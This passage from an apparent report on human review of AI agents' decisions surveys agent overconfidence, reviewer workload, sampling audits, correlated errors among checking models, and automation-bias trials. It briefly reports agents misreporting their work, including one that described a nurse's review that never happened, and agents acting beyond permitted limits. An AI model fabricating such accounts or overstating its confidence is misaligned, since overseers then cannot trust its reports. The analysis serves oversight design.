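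Recent agents have overstated their chances of success by far more than that. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 100 programming tasks to agents built on three leading models of the time, then had agents built on the same models estimate the probability that the finished work was correct. With Gemini 3 Pro, the average estimate was 77% and the success rate was 22%. The figures were 73% and 35% with GPT-5.2 Codex, and 61% and 27% with Claude Opus 4.5.

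The agents' estimates barely separated good work from bad. This was a more serious problem than overstatement, because a firm could correct a constant overstatement by subtracting it. Given a random success and a random failure, the agent gave the success the higher estimate only 51% to 58% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Asking the agents to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points, and may also have improved the ranking for two of the three models. The exact figures won't carry over to insurance, because the agents were tested on programming and newer models have since replaced them.

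In the study, the agents' estimates tended to be slightly more informative before they saw the finished work than afterwards, though the differences were not statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking result is reassuring. This fits the rehabilitation case well, because the agent has a consistent summary and a matching policy, so it has no reason to report doubt about a note it never opened.

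DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on tasks that included loan approval. The models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and condition. They also differed widely in how readily they escalated. Some preferred to act even when they were right only slightly more than half the time, while others preferred to escalate at over 90% accuracy. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, but it underestimated itself by as much as 38 percentage points on some loan applications and overestimated itself by up to 27 points when judging whether online comments were toxic. A bank that checked only the average would have missed both. (In the loan data, "right" means that the model agreed with the lender's recorded decision, which may itself have been a mistake.)

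Training can fix part of the problem. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained a small model to compare the expected costs, and it then made the correct choice almost every time, even on a task it hadn't been trained on. But the researchers had supplied p, the likely accuracy of its prediction. Without p, which it hadn't learned to estimate, the model invented accuracy figures and its score fell to about 84%.

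*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) comes closer to finding p. It rewarded a small agent for confidence that matched its eventual results in text-based games. The agent's early estimates became useful for identifying which tasks it would probably fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail. An insurer's agent trained this way might learn that rehabilitation requests are harder than requests for walkers, but its confidence probably wouldn't reflect that it had missed a note in this woman's file.

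The inflated confidence figures may result from how language models work internally. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports that a small set of components inside a model produces much of the overconfidence in its stated figures, and that these components respond little to whether the answer is correct.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' stated confidence scores are useful for ranking cases, but not as probabilities unless someone first recalibrates them against real outcomes. After testing the scores on its own cases, an insurer could use them to decide which denials a physician reads first. It shouldn't skip a review because the agent's confidence is high.

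Triggers such as the type of decision or a gap in the action log are safer because they don't depend on the agent's assessment of itself. In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) propose writing the points at which a person must approve into the application's specification and having separate software enforce them. They have built a prototype of the core mechanisms. The approach can't cover every risky case in advance, but an agent can't bypass a required approval by being overconfident.

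### Too many referrals for the reviewers

The routing rule assumes that a reviewer is available. Suppose the insurer's agent refers 1,000 recommended denials a day to four physicians, who each work 480 minutes. Without breaks, they have 1,920 minutes in total, or 1.92 minutes per case, which is too little time to read a hospital record.

The catch rate falls when reviewers have to hurry, so the insurer can't keep using 60% in the formula. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. After a promotion, they searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

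If a proper review takes 12 minutes, the four physicians can review 160 denials a day. A random 160 would include about five wrong denials, and the physicians would correct three. If all 160 came from the 200 denials with unopened therapy notes, they would include 16 wrong denials, and the physicians would correct nearly ten. To correct as many by reviewing all 1,000, the physicians would have to catch 32% of the wrong denials while spending less than two minutes on each case.

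Yu and colleagues prove that, with a fixed number of reviews, the policy that saves the most is to rank cases by expected saving and review those with the highest first. Each extra review then saves less than the one before. When reviews differ in length, it is better to rank cases by expected saving per minute of review.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) models experts who have a queue of cases, where each new referral delays the cases behind it. The best policy weighs the risk of error against this delay and the cost of the review, so whether a case goes to an expert depends on the backlog. *Queue & AI* (2026) also finds that a case must look riskier to justify review when the queue is congested.

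This is sensible for an ordinary question-answering service but uncomfortable for decisions with legal effect, because a physician might review a patient's denial on a quiet Tuesday but not the same denial on a busy Friday. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer. If referrals exceed it, the firm must slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. That seems better for significant decisions, although an insurer can slow its agent only as far as legal deadlines allow.

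Adding reviewers may also be cheaper than it looks. Giving each of the 1,000 denials 12 minutes would take 25 physicians. On the invented figures, their work would produce a net gain of $40,300 a day, so reviewers are short because of the insurer's budget and because it doesn't count the patients' losses. But labour is a large part of what agents cost to run. Pan, a technology officer at the software company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey estimate in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*. The estimate put human oversight at 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent. It covers only that one use, and Pan's company sells software for agents.

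A firm should work out the number of referrals before it buys an agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends converting every referral percentage into an expected number of cases. Accuracy alone doesn't reliably predict that number. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which two systems differed by 0.3 percentage points in accuracy when working alone. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%.

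### Sampling the cases that nobody reviewed

The insurer never learns whether an unreviewed approval was right, so routing mistakes stay hidden. Saketos and colleagues show how this can mislead a system that learns from expert feedback. A few good results can make a category of cases seem safe, so the system stops sending them to experts and gets no evidence that could correct that impression. Their algorithm therefore treats a category as unsafe until experts have reviewed enough of its cases.

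A simpler safeguard is to review a random sample of the cases the agent handled alone. If the true error rate is p, n random cases contain no errors with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if reviewers examine 300 cases and find no errors, the insurer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take 3,000 cases with no errors.

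The sample size needed depends on the decision it informs. Reviewing the therapy approvals is worthwhile only if their error rate is above 26%, so a dozen cases without errors are enough to show that review isn't worthwhile. For the denials, where the threshold is about 1.7%, it would take around 180 cases without errors. But if the true error rate for denials is 1.25%, a sample of 180 has about a 90% chance of containing at least one error. The insurer would then need a sample of at least a couple of thousand to show that the rate is below the threshold.

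The bound also assumes that reviewers find every error in the sample. If they catch only 60%, the bound rises from 3/n to 5/n, or from 1% to about 1.7% for 300 cases. Reviewers should therefore spend longer on each sampled case than they would on a case in the daily queue.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) adds that the simple bound needs adjusting when cases are clustered or when some are more likely to be sampled than others. If 300 approvals come from six hospitals, and the agent misreads one hospital's forms, the effective sample size is closer to six than to 300.

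### Losses without a price and errors that repeat

The $5,000 loss is the least reliable number in the example. It has to cover days of therapy, a possibly permanent loss of movement and the unfairness of a denial that nobody properly considered, none of which has a market price.

An insurer can partly avoid the problem by calculating how large the loss would have to be to justify a review. With the other figures unchanged, reviewing the average denial is worthwhile if a wrongful denial would do more than about $2,760 of harm. Most people would agree that losing a place in rehabilitation after a stroke is worse than that, even if they couldn't agree on a dollar figure. The method helps less when the threshold is close to what people think the harm is worth.

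Adding up losses also allows many small savings to outweigh a serious wrong to one person. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* proposes hard limits to prevent this. A system that might exceed the limit for a critical type of error is not allowed to run automatically, however good its average performance is. The proposal has not yet been tested in practice, but hard limits are better suited to protecting rights than a single total is.

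The routing rule undervalues review when an agent's errors share a cause. Thirty wrong denials could be 30 unrelated slips, or they could all come from one misreading of the policy that affects 30 stroke patients. The expected loss is the same in both cases, but in the second, a physician who finds one error can lead the insurer to the other 29, and the rule counts only the one she finds.

Having other models check the agent and involving a person only when they disagree is a popular way to save reviewers' time, but it also misses errors when shared causes lead the models to make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models become more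 capable.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on legal questions and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, so the majority vote discarded useful information about where the models disagreed. A firm that uses several models should probably send a case to a person when even one model gives a different answer, though the models can still be wrong when they all agree.

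### Legal duties as constraints

Where the law requires a person to review a decision, the firm has to treat that duty as a constraint and look for the cheapest legal policy. Pan notes that a checkpoint may remain necessary for audit or accountability even if reviewers rarely intervene.

The firm should therefore begin by listing what its agent does and whom it affects. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) calls this list the basic compliance task for providers, and matches common agents to the laws they trigger. For example, an agent that processes invoices mostly raises ordinary data protection questions, but becomes high-risk under the AI Act if it starts to assess people's creditworthiness. The firm can then apply the routing rule to the decisions the law leaves open.

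| Decision | Result of the calculation | Legal duty | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage denial, therapy notes unopened | Review | A clinician must review it | Prior approval |
| Medicare Advantage denial, all notes opened | Don't review | A clinician must review it | Prior approval |
| Medicare Advantage approval of therapy sessions | Don't review | No clinician required | Sampling review |
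| Refusal of a consumer loan in the EU | Depends on the bank's figures | No solely automated refusal without an exception | Prior approval, or an exception with its safeguards |

In the example, the Medicare rule requires the insurer to review the 800 denials that the calculation would have left to the agent, at a cost of $32,000. Those reviews prevent $30,000 of losses, mostly to patients, but wrongful overrides cost $7,900. The net cost to patients and insurer together is $9,900 per 1,000 denials, which is modest for a rule that protects patients when an insurer underestimates its error rate.

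Even when the law settles who gets a review, the calculation can help decide how much time physicians spend on each case. Twenty-five physicians with a combined 12,000 minutes a day could spend 28 minutes on each of the 200 denials with unopened notes and 8 minutes on each of the other 800. If 8 minutes is too short to consider the patient's own history and clinical notes, as the Medicare rules require, the insurer has to hire more physicians or reduce the number of denials the agent recommends.

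## Experiments on whether experts catch a system's errors

The routing rule depends on the reviewer's catch rate and wrongful override rate, and experiments can provide both. In some experiments, researchers plant errors in the advice that professionals receive, and in others they use errors the system made on its own.

Automation bias leads to two types of error, according to *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*. In an error of commission, a clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an error of omission, the clinician fails to act because the system gave no prompt. A physician who approves the rehabilitation denial with the day-five therapy note in front of her makes an error of commission. A bank investigator who never looks into the furniture importer, because the agent closed the alert, makes an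 error of omission. The trials with physicians mostly measure errors of commission, since participants nearly always have a recommendation to accept or reject.

### Accuracy, catch rate and wrongful override rate

Most trials report the accuracy of the final decision, the share of cases decided correctly after the reviewer has seen the advice. Accuracy can be high even if the reviewer contributes nothing, because a reviewer who approves everything unread is as accurate as the agent but catches none of its errors.

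*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to calculate all three measures. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries who work in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They answered each question alone, then saw an answer from CORA, an AI system that searches medical guidelines and a textbook and cites the passages it used. They could then keep or change their own answer. The errors were CORA's own, and the study invitation didn't mention that there would be any.

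The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts imply the following breakdown of their 736 final answers.

| | Physician's final answer right | Physician's final answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 577 | 67 | 644 |
| CORA wrong | 31 | 61 | 92 |
| Total | 608 | 128 | 736 |

The physicians caught 31 of CORA's 92 wrong answers (34%) and wrongly overrode 67 of its 644 correct ones (10%). CORA alone was right 87.5% of the time. The physicians did better with CORA than without it, but would have done better still by accepting every answer it gave.

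Chanda and colleagues report a more favorable result, with physicians resisting wrong advice 65% of the time. But this figure covers only the 48 cases in which the physician's first answer was right. In the other 44 cases where CORA was wrong, the physician's first answer was also wrong and none of the final answers were right, so physicians caught CORA's errors only on questions they had already answered correctly themselves.

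Reviewers working through an approval queue normally see the recommendation before forming their own view, so they may catch fewer than 34% of the errors. But they can open the patient's file, whereas the physicians in the study were told not to consult colleagues, textbooks or other outside sources.

With these rates in place of the invented 60% and 2%, the physician's corrections in the rehabilitation example would save about $51 per denial, and her wrongful overrides would cost about $50. The insurer would get almost nothing for the $40 it pays her. No insurer should adopt these rates, because questions about skin disease are too different from coverage decisions. But when an agent is usually right, even a fairly small rate of wrongful overrides can cancel out the savings from the errors a reviewer catches.

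The study has other limits. CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, which newer models have since surpassed, and the study used only questions for which CORA's search had found enough evidence. The physicians also looked at every question twice, so some of the improvement may have come from reconsidering their answers.

### Studies from before 2025

Ben Green and Yiling Chen's *Disparate Interactions* (2019) is an early experiment on people who make predictions with a risk score. Online workers estimated whether criminal defendants would miss their court date or be arrested again before trial. Even those who saw the score were less accurate than the score alone, and they couldn't judge their own accuracy or the score's. Seeing the score also raised their estimates for Black defendants and lowered them for white defendants. The participants were members of the public, so the experiment is weak evidence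 about judges.

Wang and colleagues (2023) had 40 clinicians read knee scans for a torn ligament, with and without an AI system's help. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reports that automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with that help. This is a share of the clinicians' errors, so it doesn't show what share of the system's errors they failed to catch. For example, if the clinicians made 11 errors and five of them came from accepting the system's wrong answers, the figure would be 45.5% whether the system had been wrong five times or 50.

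In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

The broadest evidence from this period is a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. It pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. The combination tended to outperform both the person and the AI when the person was the better of the two, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

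A trial of GPT-4 from the same year had a similar result. Fifty physicians worked through written cases, and the median score was 76% for those who used the model and 74% for those who didn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

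Such trials usually emphasize whether AI helps the doctor. A firm that already has an agent and is deciding whether to add a reviewer needs to know whether the doctor and the AI system together do better than the system alone. More recent models haven't clearly changed the answer for diagnosis. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians improved whether the AI system gave the first opinion or the second, but working together was not necessarily better than the system alone.

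Accuracy counts every mistake equally, though, so a firm can't use it to decide whether a reviewer is worth her cost. The firm needs to know separately how often she catches the system's errors and how often she overrides correct decisions, and few trials report these rates.

### Physicians and planted errors

A trial in Pakistan gives the clearest evidence that wrong advice from a language model harms diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, describes the trial, which ran from June to August 2025. The researchers gave 44 physicians 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. The physicians could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of them, the researchers had planted errors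 in three of the six recommendations.

Graders scored each physician's reasoning without knowing the physician's group. Physicians given unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given recommendations with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. The first group chose the right diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second.

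Those averages understate the harm, because half of the cases in the group with planted errors had no error in them. If the physicians in that group did as well on the error-free cases as the other group did, they chose the right diagnosis in only about 62% of the cases with planted errors. The catch rate among physicians who read the wrong advice was probably lower, because the 62% includes physicians who never read it. Only about 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

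*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial with a similar design, tested a remedy. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three cases contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a rating of each recommendation based on three other models' judgements. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, though the uncertainty is wide (1.4 to 13.9 points).

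The remedy might work less well outside the experiment. Other models should detect an error that a researcher has inserted into ChatGPT's answer fairly easily, because they would not have made it themselves. Real errors are often ones that several models make, and in those cases the rating would reassure the physician about a wrong answer. A trial that used the model's natural errors, as Chanda and colleagues did, would be a harder test.

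### Lawyers, auditors and compliance staff

The evidence on legal work comes mainly from students. The most relevant trial is *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026). A court can enter a default judgment when a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, but in California debt cases it must first check that the company collecting the debt has met a list of legal requirements. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to build an assistant that reads the case file, about 55 pages on average, and assesses whether each requirement is met, with quotations from the file.

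After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students each reviewed 12 real cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Students with the assistant were 4.9 percentage points more accurate and about 26% faster than those without it. They also matched or beat the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, unlike the physicians working with CORA. This may be because the students could check most answers against a date or an amount in the file, which is easier than checking a diagnosis.

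But the trial doesn't give a catch rate for the assistant's errors. The assistant alone was right 86% of the time about the date of the last payment and whether the claim was out of time, and the students using it were right 88% of the time. With that two-point difference, the students might have corrected two errors in every 100 cases and introduced none, or corrected ten and introduced eight. The assistant alone was right 93% of the time about whether the amount requested matched the original complaint, and the students using it were right 90% of the time, so they must have introduced more errors than they corrected on that question.

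Reviewers can also become more accurate overall while missing more of the defects that matter. Students using the assistant judged correctly whether the file proved the debtor's address 91% of the time, compared with 86% without it. But when the file didn't prove the address, they caught the problem 67% of the time, compared with 75% without the assistant. That is a difference of only two cases out of 24, so it could easily be chance.

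Other legal studies measure speed or quality. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2025) tested how AI summaries and highlighting affected the efficiency of 206 law students. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a randomised study of about 100 students who used AI to revise their own legal memos. Weak drafts often improved, but strong ones sometimes got worse, so some students evidently accepted changes they should have refused. The summary gives no figure for how often this happened, and the researchers had planted no errors.

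In *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026), experienced public defenders put 100 queries to NotebookLM, Google's tool for asking questions about a set of documents. They looked for problems in the answers and found them in 66%. Nobody had planted errors in the answers, so the study can't show how many problems the defenders missed.

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) hints at what lawyers may overlook. Several models took the written part of the exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. The examining jury at first thought the models' judgments were legally valid, but after detailed marking it gave every model zero points for its use of legal provisions. The jury praised the style of the judgments, and it caught the errors because a marking scheme made it assess the provisions separately. This was an exam and not a controlled trial, but a supervising lawyer who skims a well-written brief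 is in much the same position as the jury at first glance.

Software might do part of the checking. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, then tested models on 1,300 excerpts from briefs with errors added. GPT-5, working as an agent, found 84% of the errors, but its overall score implies that more than half of its warnings were false alarms. A lawyer would have to sort the real errors from the false alarms, and the researchers didn't test how well lawyers do this.

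A search of arXiv found no trial in which auditors or compliance staff checked a language model's work, though it may have missed some. *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models* (2025) is related, but it puts the models in the auditor's role. Unless a bank has measured how often its investigators catch errors when they review closed money-laundering alerts, any rate it assumes is therefore a guess. The physicians in the trials above were making diagnoses or answering medical questions, not reviewing insurers' denials.

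### What changes the catch rate

The best evidence is on expertise. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. The radiologists were shown suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to earn the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports how often each group rated the mammograms correctly, and the rates below come from those figures.

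| Radiologists | Catch rate | Wrongful override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19.8% | 20.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 24.8% | 18.7% |
| Very experienced | 45.5% | 17.7% |

The very experienced readers caught more than twice as many errors as the inexperienced ones but still missed more than half. They also overrode correct suggestions slightly less often. A firm that looked only at accuracy might not notice the difference. If the suggestions were wrong 3% of the time and these rates stayed the same, the very experienced readers would be right about 81% of the time and the inexperienced ones about 78%.

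*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that junior trainees and people outside their specialty agree with wrong AI output more often. This supports Medicare's requirement that the reviewing physician have expertise relevant to the case. The same review says that people defer more when an output is harder to check, which is bad news for agents, whose output can depend on dozens of documents. It cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice pushed accuracy below what they achieved without advice. (It also says that correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as probable, which must refer to the odds unless the professionals were right less than a tenth of the time unaided.)

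None of these trials varied the error rate, and errors were common in all of them. Half of the recommendations were wrong in the trials with planted errors, 30% of the later mammogram suggestions were wrong, and CORA was wrong 12.5% of the time. The agent in the rehabilitation example is wrong 3% of the time, so a physician might approve 30 correct denials in a row before seeing a wrong one, and by then may have stopped expecting errors.

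Research on visual search suggests that people miss far more targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to luggage screening. The volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. Reading a hospital record is a different task, but the result is a reason to expect that reviewers would catch a smaller share of errors from an agent that is seldom wrong than they did in the trials.

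There is even less evidence on time pressure. The trials had different time limits, but they also had different tasks, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of time. The study of patent examiners is better evidence that hurried reviewers miss more. Worledge and colleagues note that real court staff may have as little as four minutes per case, and suspect that a shorter limit would have hurt the students without the assistant more than those with it. If so, hurried reviewers gain more from the system's help, but they also have less time to find its errors.

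Regulators mention training about automation bias more than any other remedy. Yet all the participants in the Pakistani trial had taken the 20-hour course, and the planted errors still lowered their scores substantially. With no untrained group for comparison, the trial can't show whether the course helped, and the physicians might have done even worse without it. Still, the result suggests that a certificate from such a course is poor evidence that a reviewer will catch errors. A firm that relies on training to meet the AI Act's requirements on competence and awareness of automation bias would have a stronger argument if it tested its reviewers on cases with known errors.

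### From written cases to an agent's work

The lack of real patients, backlogs and legal liability could bias these results in either direction. Liability might make a physician read more carefully, or make her reluctant to depart from a recommendation because she would later have to explain why.

Some evidence suggests that people check more carefully in an experiment than in their ordinary work. Worledge and colleagues examined a random sample of 100 requests for default judgment at the Californian court and found six with defects serious enough to rule out a judgment. The court had not rejected any of the 100 on any of the grounds that the researchers checked. In the experiment, the law students without the assistant rejected 79% of requests with such defects, though they had more time than court staff and an explicit checklist.

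*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested a chatbot in real care without planting errors, so it can't show what happened when the chatbot was wrong. It found no systematic difference between the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help and the notes of those who didn't, and takes this as evidence that physicians weren't simply adopting the chatbot's content. But if the chatbot was usually right, physicians who copied it and physicians who ignored it might well have written similar notes.

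Most randomised evidence also comes from fixed written cases, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out. A written case normally contains the facts needed to reach the right answer, and the participant has to notice that the advice doesn't fit those facts. The physician in the rehabilitation case would have to suspect that a note was missing, which the trials with physicians didn't test. The catch rates in those trials may greatly overstate how often physicians would catch this kind of error.

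An agent also gives its reviewer more to read and more to approve. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes users who are shown intermediate steps faster than they can assess them, and who stop paying attention after approving many requests in a row. It also argues that long use of such systems erodes the skills a reviewer needs. It is a position paper based on other people's research, and trials that last an afternoon can't test its claim about long use. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the court, which could show whether reviewers become more or less careful as they get used to the assistant.

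The design closest to reviewing an agent's work comes from machine learning. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) planted 36 errors in a scientific paper written by an AI agent and gave researchers both the paper and the agent's code, which let them compare what the agent reported with what it had done. The experiment is too small to give a reliable catch rate, with only four people in one of the groups, and the reviewers' work didn't require a professional licence. An insurer could still copy the design by giving its physicians complete hospital records and agent summaries with a therapy note deliberately removed.

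## What a reviewer needs to know about an agent's output

The physician in the rehabilitation case has the licence and the authority to overrule the agent, but nothing on her screen gives her a reason to. General laws on automated decisions list what overseers must be able to do, such as interpret an output and override it, but give firms little help in deciding which facts to show a reviewer.

To disagree with the agent on good grounds, the physician needs to know:

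- the legal test that the decision has to meet;
- the evidence the agent used, and where each piece came from;
- the evidence it looked for and didn't find, or could have opened and didn't;
- the steps it took and the tools it used;
- the limits of its authority;
- its error rate on similar cases;
- any recent change to its model or instructions.

### Which error each item exposes

An agent can get every fact right and still answer the wrong question. Suppose the criterion in the insurer's policy is whether a patient can be expected to take part in an intensive programme after admission, but the agent checks whether she could already do so on day two. The denial would look well supported, but the physician can catch the error if the policy's wording is shown next to the agent's paraphrase.

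A reviewer needs to know the source of each fact because a summary can make old information look current. "Tolerates 30 minutes of therapy" reads like a description of the patient today unless the summary also cites "therapist's note, day two," which shows that the observation is several days old. The date gives the physician a reason to check whether there is a later note.

If the agent listed what it didn't find or open, the physician would see directly that the note from day five was missing. Without that list, a sentence such as "no evidence that the patient tolerates intensive therapy" is ambiguous. The agent may have read every therapy note and found nothing in her favour, used the wrong search term, or left some notes unopened. The physician should give the sentence much weight only in the first case.

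Omissions are common in AI-written medical text. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits of AI-written clinical notes in which omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors. In *OmitEHR* (2026), software flagged possible omissions in 25 AI-written summaries of hospital stays, and two clinicians checked the ten most likely ones for each summary. Both clinicians confirmed at least one clinically meaningful omission in 24 of the 25. The hospital summaries are similar to what the agent writes at step 3 of the rehabilitation case, though none of these texts were coverage decisions.

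The steps and tools show whether the work behind a summary took place. In the cataract case, an agent described a nurse's review that had never happened. A reviewer who saw an empty list of tools would have known this at once. The steps also show what the agent has already done in the outside world, such as emailing the woman's file to another hospital.

The physician can recognise an action as a breach only by knowing what the insurer allowed. For example, the agent might message the hospital to say that a request for skilled nursing will go through today, and the insurer may have permitted such messages, forbidden them or never considered them. Baum and colleagues sort such failures by whether they occur in specifying the rules, translating them for the agent, complying with them or inspecting the results, and each type needs a different repair.

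Error rates help the physician decide how closely to check the agent's work, but an average can falsely reassure her. In the invented figures used to calculate routing, the agent was wrong in 3% of its recommended denials overall and in 10% of those where it had left a therapy note unopened. She needs the second figure for this patient. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026), a guide for clinicians, similarly advises them to ask whether anyone has studied a tool on patients like theirs.

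An insurer needs good records to produce such a rate. ICO's *Human review* recommends logging the decisions that reviewers override and their reasons for doing so. But overrides include only the errors that somebody noticed, so a rate based on them alone will be too low, especially for omissions. To correct for this, the insurer also has to count the errors it finds in sampling review.

A change of model or instructions can make last month's error rate irrelevant. If the insurer tells its agent to concentrate on the admission assessment, the agent may start to miss later notes that it used to read. The physician is badly placed to notice this. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes people who correct single outputs from those who monitor a system across many cases, and changes in performance are visible mainly to the second group, so someone has to tell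 the physician about them.

### Experiments on explanations

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether a system's explanations help reviewers find its errors. They gave 457 clinicians in 13 US states nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. Six of the cases came with an AI model's predictions, and in three of those six the researchers had made the model systematically biased. About half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

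Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The biased predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points when shown alone and by 9.1 points when shown with explanations. The explanations may have given some protection, though clearly not enough, and the 2.3-point difference could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2).

Later work on medical images gives little reason to revise this. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. An AI system's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding an image explanation raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further improvement.

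An agent explains its output in words, which could be easier to check than a highlighted patch of an X-ray. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

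Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors, but their figures on wrong advice don't support this well. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the model 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time with the plain output. With a list of five diagnoses, they gave the model's wrong first choice 80% of the time.

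Part of the gain may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it didn't. The step-by-step format still did better after adjusting for whether the model was correct, but format made no significant difference in the cases where the model was equally right or wrong in all formats. GPT-4 is also an old model now.

### Links to sources

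A link gives the reviewer something to check besides the agent's own words. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared links with explanations in an experiment with 308 US adults. Participants answered difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water. For each question, they saw an answer from a fictional AI model called Theta, which was right half of the time. The answer came with an explanation, clickable sources, both or neither. The figures below were calculated from the published agreement rates, since with two possible answers, anyone who rejected a wrong answer from Theta was right.

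| What came with Theta's answer | Catch rate | Wrongful override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% |
| Sources | 31.8% | 26.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 23.1% | 20.1% |

The catch rates are low partly because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong unaided, so the differences between the rows matter more than the rates themselves. Explanations made participants agree with Theta more often whether it was right or wrong. Sources improved both rates. Participants caught hardly more errors with both sources and an explanation than with neither, which is discouraging because agents usually supply both.

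Most participants in the experiment (189 of 308) never clicked on a source. Experts can be careless about checking sources too. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts compared an AI system's answers about scholarly papers with the papers themselves, but only one checked unprompted whether the system's citations were correct.

A physician who follows every link in the rehabilitation summary will still not find the error, because the relevant link leads to the therapist's note from day two, which the agent reported accurately. Reviewers can catch misquotations and invented sources by following links, but the links won't lead them to documents the agent didn't cite.

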